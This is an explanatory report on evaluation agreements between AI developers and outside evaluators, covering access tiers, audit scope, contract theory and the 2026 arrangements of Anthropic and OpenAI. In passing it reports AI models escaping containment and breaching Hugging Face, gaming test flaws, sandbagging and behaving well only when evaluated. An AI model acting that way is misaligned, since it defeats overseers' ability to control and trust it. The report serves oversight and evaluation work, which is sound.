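# Contracts between AI developers and external evaluators: access, audit scope and renegotiation

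## Who the parties are and what they promise each other

Developers of advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, let outside organisations test their models and sometimes inspect their safety practices. These organisations are called external evaluators. An evaluator's contract with the developer, the evaluation agreement, sets out what the evaluator may see and run, which questions it should answer, what it must keep confidential, whether it gets paid and what it may publish. Most of the people who rely on the findings have not seen the agreement.

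NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* says that researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Evaluators may also assess a company's safety procedures. A developer can use the findings to fix a fault, postpone a release or make the model refuse certain requests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test settings.

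### The evaluators and the people who rely on them

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators. Many of the organisations are nonprofits. One of them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. However, developers give it large amounts of free model usage, and it has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC (2026).

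Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, a startup that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, had about 30 employees in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round that August. The consulting firm Accenture is far larger. Staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access close to that of employees. Anthropic pays for this work directly. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to business customers.

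Governments have evaluators too, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI. Despite being state bodies, they have so far often tested models only at the developer's invitation. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI had been unable to test properly whether the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) added that a company has no obligation to listen to its evaluators. The categories also overlap, since AISI is one of METR's funders.

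The public, which includes users, businesses that build on the models, legislators, and anyone a failure could hurt, does not sign these contracts. It learns what the developer chooses to print in its system card (the report that accompanies a new model) and what the evaluator has permission to publish. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, described transparency to NPR as "quite poor overall right now".

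### From the 2023 pilots to the summer of 2026

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she founded ARC Evals that year within the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. In the first half of 2023, her group tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. ARC Evals wanted to know whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles, and it called its first public report on the method a pilot study. The group became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

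OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final version that went on sale. It also did not let them fine-tune the model (train it further on tasks of their choosing). The final version was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version, with fine-tuning.

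Outsiders nevertheless began to call METR an auditor. In May 2024 Barnes corrected them in a post titled *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. She wrote that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, but had carried out informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release decision, and METR had less access than a proper evaluation needs. The conditions she listed as missing are a fair first sketch of what an audit would require.

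The pilots had not led to regular testing either. Days before Barnes's post, Stein-Perlman (2024) observed in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the two tests in 2023. Stein-Perlman also warned against counting every outside tester as an evaluator. In external red-teaming, a developer invites experts to probe a model freely for perhaps ten hours each, whereas an evaluation organisation brings a standard set of tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop.

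By 2026 the arrangements had become more formal, although METR still called that year's exercise a pilot. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. This time METR published a report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and stated at the top that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

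Outside review became a public issue that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR staff to help investigate. By the end of September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed embedding outside evaluators in their companies, and METR's president had submitted testimony to the US Senate.

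### Three kinds of obligation

News coverage of those weeks ran together three things that differ in who is bound and who can change the terms.

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test, limit, delay or disclose something under given conditions. The most detailed are frontier safety policies, in which developers set out how they will evaluate and reduce severe risks. At least eight companies had published one by February 2025, according to METR's *Updates*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made another safety commitment in September 2026 when he pledged to embed independent evaluators. The accord that President Trump called "morally binding", which technology executives signed at the White House the same month, is also a safety commitment.

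An evaluation agreement is a contract with a named organisation, unlike a public promise to be evaluated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed Amodei's idea, but for some weeks afterwards the company had no contracts in place. In October it said publicly that it was still "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors".

NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law required an AI developer to use a third-party evaluator. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use one. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

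| | Safety commitment | Evaluation agreement | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The developer | The developer and the evaluator | Everyone within its reach |
| Who can change it | The developer alone | Both parties together, unless the contract gives one of them that right | The legislature |
| Who can enforce it | Mostly critics, customers and staff; a court only if a law or contract takes up the promise | Either party, in court | Public authorities and courts |

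A developer can truthfully say "Outside experts test our models" even if its agreement gives those experts only a few days and no right to publish. Readers may come away with a mistaken idea of what the agreement allows, without the developer necessarily having broken any law.

### A builder, an owner and an inspector

In such arrangements, economists call the party that wants something done the principal and the party that does it the agent. For example, when an owner hires a builder to put up a house and an inspector checks the work, the owner is the principal and the builder is the agent. Their interests can conflict because the owner wants deep foundations but the builder has to pay for the concrete.

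The standard model, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) presents it, has the agent choose an action *a*, such as how much care to take. The action costs the agent *c(a)* and brings the principal a benefit

π = *b(a)* + ε,

where ε stands for luck. If the owner could see *a*, and a court could confirm it, she would make the payment depend on *a* and the problem would disappear. Usually she cannot, so she ties the payment to π instead: whether the cellar stays dry, say. A careful builder may then lose money over one very wet winter, and will want compensation for bearing that risk.

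A fact is observable if a party to the contract can see it, and verifiable if a court, or whoever else enforces the contract, can establish it. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, trace the distinction to work by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986. Suppose the owner catches the builder thinning the mortar. The thin mortar is observable, because both of them know about it, but it is not verifiable if, by the time of a trial, plaster covers the wall and the court has only her word against his.

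An inspector can see things that the owner cannot and can also produce a signed record that a court will accept, but may do the first without the second. ARC Evals was in roughly that position in 2023. Its staff could observe how unreleased models behaved, but had no right of their own to tell anyone outside the companies what they saw.

In ordinary speech, and in the phrase "safety commitment", a commitment is a stated promise. In contract theory, commitment is a party's ability to bind itself to terms it can't escape later, even when it would like to. A builder who promises to finish a house by the end of June has made a commitment in the ordinary sense. If he also leaves a deposit with a bank, which will pay it to the owner on 1 July if the house is unfinished, he has come closer to commitment in the contract theory sense.

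He has only come closer, because he and the owner can still go to the bank together and change the instruction. This would be renegotiation, which means replacing agreed terms with new ones that all parties accept. Earlier theorists often assumed that the parties could rule it out. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) instead let the parties renegotiate after the agent has acted but before anyone observes the consequences. By Rubinstein and Wolinsky's rough definition, a contract is renegotiation-proof if there is no stage at which both parties would gain by replacing it with another.

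A unilateral revision is one made without anyone else's consent. For example, if the builder's van promises oak beams in every house, he can paint over "oak" and write "timber". A customer whose contract specifies oak keeps her claim, but people who had only read the van lose the promise and have no say in the change.

AI development only partly fits the model of an owner, a builder and an inspector. The public is in the owner's position, since it wants safe models and suffers from unsafe ones, and the developer is in the builder's. But the developer also chooses the inspector, controls its access and, in Accenture's case, pays its fee. Considered alone, the evaluation agreement makes the developer the principal and the evaluator its agent. Many safety commitments also resemble advertising more than a contract. A theory of renegotiation applies directly only where another party has to agree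 to the change, and it is often unclear who that party would be.

The theory gives a default answer to who controls the inspection. A contract that cannot cover every eventuality has to specify who decides if the parties disagree, as *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016) explains in its account of Hart's work. Ownership commonly settles this, because an owner may use an asset in any way that a prior contract, custom or law does not forbid. The developer owns the model and the records of its behaviour, so it decides whatever the evaluation agreement and the law leave open.

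Letting the inspector see more is the obvious remedy, but it can weaken the contract's threats if the parties can renegotiate. In support of the remedy, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed separately in 1979 that an optimal contract links payment to every outcome that can carry information about what the agent did. But suppose the owner has a second house to build, and the contract bars the builder from that job if the first roof leaks. The threat holds if the inspector reports only the leak. If the inspector also discovers that this is the best builder in the county, who merely had a careless week, the owner has a reason to keep him. The builder wants the second job too, so they agree to remove the clause. A builder who expects this has less reason to be careful on the first house. This raises the questions of who decides what the inspector may look at, and whether looking at less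 can make a promise firmer.

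## Access: what an evaluator may see and run

The developer owns the model, so an external evaluator starts with the access any customer has and must negotiate for more. They negotiate how closely the evaluator may work with the model, what it may learn about how the developer built and tested it, and how much time it has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) organizes these into a taxonomy, based on a survey of published evaluation reports and the research literature. The taxonomy covers tests of whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

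### The model, the information and the time

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator can test only the public product, after release. The product's guardrails may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave the evaluator with too few results to draw firm conclusions. The public also has access to the model before the evaluator can find out whether it is dangerous.

Black-box access before release lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers without seeing the model's inner workings. The developer can make this access much more useful in several ways. It can share the raw reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), which helps the evaluator tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. It can let the evaluator switch off the classifiers (separate filters that screen prompts and answers). It can also supply checkpoints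 (copies of the model saved during training) and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

With grey-box access, the evaluator can also use its own data to fine-tune the model and see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one). White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal calculations and lets it fine-tune the model towards any objective it can define.

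A developer can give an evaluator white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and have the evaluator work through an interface or on site. However, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, define white-box access as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Two agreements that both promise "white-box access" could therefore grant very different things.

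The taxonomy divides information about the model into four groups: training data, the planned deployment set-up, the developer's internal evaluations and its safety measures. A developer can disclose more or less about each. On internal evaluations, for example, it might only confirm that its results agree with the evaluator's, or it might hand over full reports and transcripts. METR's access has varied between developers. OpenAI once gave it an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator has to take the developer's word for such an attestation. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of a review by a team inside Anthropic, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The draft review showed METR how Anthropic's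 own staff had assessed the report.

The taxonomy's four groups do not include conversations with staff. This is a gap, because much of the argument over access in autumn 2026 was about who could talk to whom.

Evaluators have usually had little time to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025 and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The UK's AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. All of these periods are well below the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

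According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during a longer evaluation and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

More information is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to read it. When two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three,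 Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### What each Access Level can establish

Charnock and colleagues combine the three lines into three Access Levels, partly to give some content to the word "appropriate" in the EU code.

Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of black-box access, including the extras described above, and minimal information. The evaluator learns which topics the developer left out of the training data, for instance, but not what proportion of the data deals with dangerous subjects. A successful test shows that the model has the ability or that the safeguard has a flaw, but if every test fails, the evaluator can conclude only that the obvious approaches do not work. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Charnock and colleagues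 think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

Access Level 2 (AL2) adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own evaluation methods. The evaluator can fine-tune the model to estimate what it could do for someone who had trained its refusals away, and can use token probabilities to measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, 1,000 queries will probably miss it, but an evaluator who knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability directly. AL2 does not give evaluators enough access to determine whether a model is sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could offer this level today without much security risk.

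Access Level 3 (AL3) adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which the safety filters act, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. The evaluator can look for signs of sandbagging inside the model and check the developer's published results against its records. The evidence for AL3 comes from experiments with open models, whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the claim that AL3 gives the most accurate results for the leading commercial models was a plausible extrapolation.

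AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days, yet the paper describes an AL1 evaluator as too rushed to design its own tests and says AL2 allows more time. An agreement that cites a level should therefore also state the number of days.

Even AL3 deals mainly with the model and its safeguards, but some dangers arise from what a company does with a model before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and it called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo stood to gain from such a policy, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator,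 but its point about timing holds regardless.

### A failed test, a user and a thief

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can help a novice break into a power company's control system. The evaluator has ordinary black-box access, with the safeguards on. It makes 300 independent attempts, and all of them fail.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. The evaluator can therefore say, with roughly 95% confidence, that its prompts work less than 1% of the time on this version of the model with these safeguards.

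A test with no successes is useful evidence about casual users who ask in much the same way, but it doesn't prove that users are harmless. A model that helps once in 200 attempts would show no successes in the test about 22% of the time, and a popular product receives far more than 200 attempts. The calculation also covers only the kinds of prompt in the test, and users will think of prompts that the evaluator didn't try.

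The same 300 failures tell us almost nothing about what a thief could do with stolen weights. The model may have lacked the ability, but it may also have refused, or a classifier may have blocked the answer. A thief runs the model without the classifier and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Nobody can suspend his account or limit his queries, and he can take as long as he likes.

To learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, the evaluator has to try some of the same things. It can repeat the test on a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, which AL1 allows. If the model still fails, refusals and filters are probably not the reason. The evaluator can then fine-tune the model on relevant material, which requires AL2. Charnock and colleagues say that this gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. But the bound depends on how much effort the evaluator puts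 in, and a government that had stolen the weights could put in far more than a nonprofit with three weeks. Fine-tuning tests also matter when no one has stolen the weights, because some developers let customers fine-tune models themselves.

ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, so its failure to elicit a dangerous ability did not rule out that someone who stole the model could elicit one by fine-tuning it.

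### What deeper access costs

Developers have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can let an outsider infer a model's size and some of its internal design. An evaluator's notes on how it got past the safeguards would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Hurel and colleagues tried to put such worries in order for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven categories of risk:

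- model theft
- capability reconstruction
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

They treat weaponisation as a possible result of these. The matrix gives each combination an indicative severity rating, which should guide the choice of protection. The protections may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the framework assigns each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, a developer worried about showing token probabilities could give the evaluator an account that expires after three weeks instead of refusing the request.

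The severity ratings are judgements based on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individuals. In all, 39 experts took part, some of them from the developers, and Google supported the project. The paper describes its risks and ratings as incomplete, and it leaves out evaluation by government regulators. All seven categories concern what may go wrong when a developer grants access. The matrix has no column for the risk that an evaluator misses a dangerous ability because it had too little access, so anyone who uses the matrix to set the terms of an agreement has to weigh that risk separately.

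METR (2026) takes its own precautions against leaks by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. It applies these levels to unreleased models, its relationships with developers and its funding. Tests can also go beyond their intended boundaries. After outside cyber tests of its models did so, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and the isolation, monitoring and stop conditions that such tests need. Evaluators need lowered safeguards to learn what someone who stole a model could do with it, so the added scrutiny falls on the tests that are most informative about the worst cases.

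The evaluator also needs to keep its tests private. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model on them, and the score will improve even if the model is no safer. This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example if the evaluator's queries end up in the training data. A model might also learn to recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Apollo raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception might have reflected its awareness of being evaluated. For such reasons, Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that effective evaluation of proprietary systems requires mutual privacy, which protects the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model.

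Ordinary black-box access does not keep an evaluator's test questions secret from the developer, because every query passes through the developer's servers. In principle, a secure enclave (a sealed computing environment) could run the tests on the model without either side seeing what the other had put in. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools still need to be more efficient on large computations and easier to operate; current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Until the tools improve, an evaluator can withhold some questions or write new ones for each model, which takes time that it often doesn't have. Embedding the evaluator's staff at the developer makes secrecy harder in one respect, because they work on the developer's machines.

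### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported that their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

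Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are hard to object to on safety grounds, but the third may also keep METR from seeing training code, which normally reveals a good deal about a model's architecture. METR had said that month that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

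Anthropic is building three tiers of access and has tied each to a right to publish:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Close to that of employees | Similar to the second tier |

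SecureBio's task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report.

Anthropic sets the strictest publication rules for the evaluators who see the least, even though those who see more could leak more. Its tiers therefore seem to reflect stages of trust more than levels of security risk. The company told Reuters that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, and that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. An evaluator in the first tier thus has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which must approve what the evaluator publishes now and will also decide whether it moves up.

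### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

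The agreements share a principle: each evaluator gets what OpenAI considers necessary for its particular task.

| Evaluator | Task | What it may see and run |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models; queries to checkpoints; relevant code and training data; records of training runs, with available reasoning traces and rewards; monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged |
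| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The internal workings of models, through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Queries to relevant checkpoints; records of the model's attempts at tasks in training and evaluation; monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; raw reasoning traces; selected evaluations; many transcripts from earlier runs; documents setting out the case that a model is safe |

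Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR chooses its own priorities within the run. OpenAI also agreed in outline to let METR assess its monitoring systems, but the two had not settled what that assessment would cover.

In several ways, these terms give evaluators more access than they had before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave outsiders more than 20 business days of access, and none that disclosed training data beyond the outline in AL1. Goodfire got the deepest access to a model's inner workings, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and it will publish only some of them. The blogger thezvi thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract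 work.

Apollo's access has the most detailed published limits. It covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. In contract theory terms, this promise is barely observable, let alone verifiable. If OpenAI withholds a file and cites intellectual property, Apollo can't read the file to check whether embarrassment was the real reason.

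These limits affect what Apollo can conclude. One claim it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt in the records would refute the claim, but Apollo would need nearly complete records to confirm it, and it will have records only for agreed models and periods. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, have said the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

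Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

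A worried employee who has to go through the company first may decide to say nothing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They have an obvious grievance, but they had also worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why the company was having these conversations after Altman's promise. thezvi quotes his account at length.

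Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They can use some of Transluce's own tools and tests, and they can request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model.

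Anthropic's agreement with METR grants broad access with named exceptions, whereas OpenAI's agreements start from a list of what the evaluator may access. The difference matters most for things nobody thought of when signing. An evaluator with broad access may come across a troubling document by accident or hear about it from a colleague. Transluce has the right to request such a document, but it first has to know the document exists.

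## Audit scope: which questions, systems and dates are covered

The audit scope sets out the claims an evaluator is to judge, the systems it is to examine and the period its findings cover. An evaluator needs this even if it can read every document at the developer. For example, an agreement might require the evaluator to judge whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It might specify that the evaluator test the version that will go on sale, with its safeguards on, and that the finding apply to the week before release. If the developer changes the safeguards a month later, the finding may no longer hold.

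An audit's scope is separate from the access the evaluator gets. Suppose a buyer hires an inspector for an old house. The owner provides keys to every room and maintenance records back to 1950, but the contract only requires the inspector to determine whether the boiler is safe. The inspector can do that very well, and may see a cracked beam without having to report it. If the contract instead requires the inspector to determine whether the house is fit to live in, but the owner only lets them see the outside, the report will establish little about the house's condition despite its broad scope.

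METR's November agreement with OpenAI is narrow in scope but provides detailed records of a single training run. More commonly, assessors have a broad mandate and little access, as when they judge a company's whole approach to safety from its published policies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal whether a developer softened or held back a bad result.

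### Wording the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test was designed to support. The claim may be about what a model can do at its best, how well a safeguard holds up, or how several models compare under the same conditions. One test seldom supports all three. For example, a fair comparison gives every model the same tools and budget, but a model may be able to do more with better tools.

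Changing only the token budget can change an evaluation's result. When the UK's AISI let models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have reported accurate results for that budget, but they would have understated what the models could do.

The claim also needs a rule for what counts as success. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

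The playbook OpenAI published on 29 May 2026 does not settle how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, as opposed to whether it is able to. Two months later, OpenAI needed outsiders to answer that kind of question about the Hugging Face breach.

Audit findings can go out of date even without a new model release, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when they stop being true. They suggest reviewing slow-changing things such as governance every six or twelve months, adding a review after a release or a serious incident, and automatically monitoring settings that may change from day to day.

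### A model, a company, an incident or a document

Most assessments so far have evaluated a model. For instance, when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it found one attack method that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A finding like this is easy to act on because it identifies a specific problem the developer can fix.

A developer's most dangerous model may not be the one on sale, since staff may be using a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. A company may also protect its product well but its weights badly, so that a thief could take the weights and use the model without going through the product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for the mistake of drawing wrong conclusions about the whole from correct findings about a part. According to OpenAI (2026), the main model in the Hugging Face breach was an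 internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An evaluator whose scope covered only models intended for release would not have examined it.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main unit and examine its governance and computing hardware as well as its models. Records of hardware use may reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has a similar scope, covering the company's models, safety practices and risk management, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* attempted something similar across four companies at once. The disadvantage is that "Does this company manage risk well?" is much harder to answer with a clear no than "Does this filter stop this request?"

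The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks a thorough incident investigation should establish. Investigators would first determine which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could provide basic facts sooner. Someone also has to decide when the incident began and ended, and a developer that chooses the dates can leave out its own earlier mistakes, intentionally or not.

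An evaluator can also review a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough, often called a safety case. METR did this with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and SecureBio is doing it with one chapter of a later report. Because the argument is written down, the reviewer can point to the step that fails. But the developer chooses which claims to make, so the review may miss a danger that the developer's staff overlooked. The reviewer may also find the reasoning sound without having checked the facts it starts from.

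Whatever the unit, a developer may put less effort into the things that the scope leaves out.

### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators' answers to the same question about the same system can deserve different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an evaluator's conclusion deserves. These differ from the Access Levels in the previous section, which describe what an evaluator may see and run. An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high AAL does not imply that the safeguards are good.

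| Level | Length and evidence | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
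| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
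| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor trusts most of what the company tells it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to check the results, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

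At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 draws on arms control treaty verification, and Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

The paper estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 its authors thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could possibly follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

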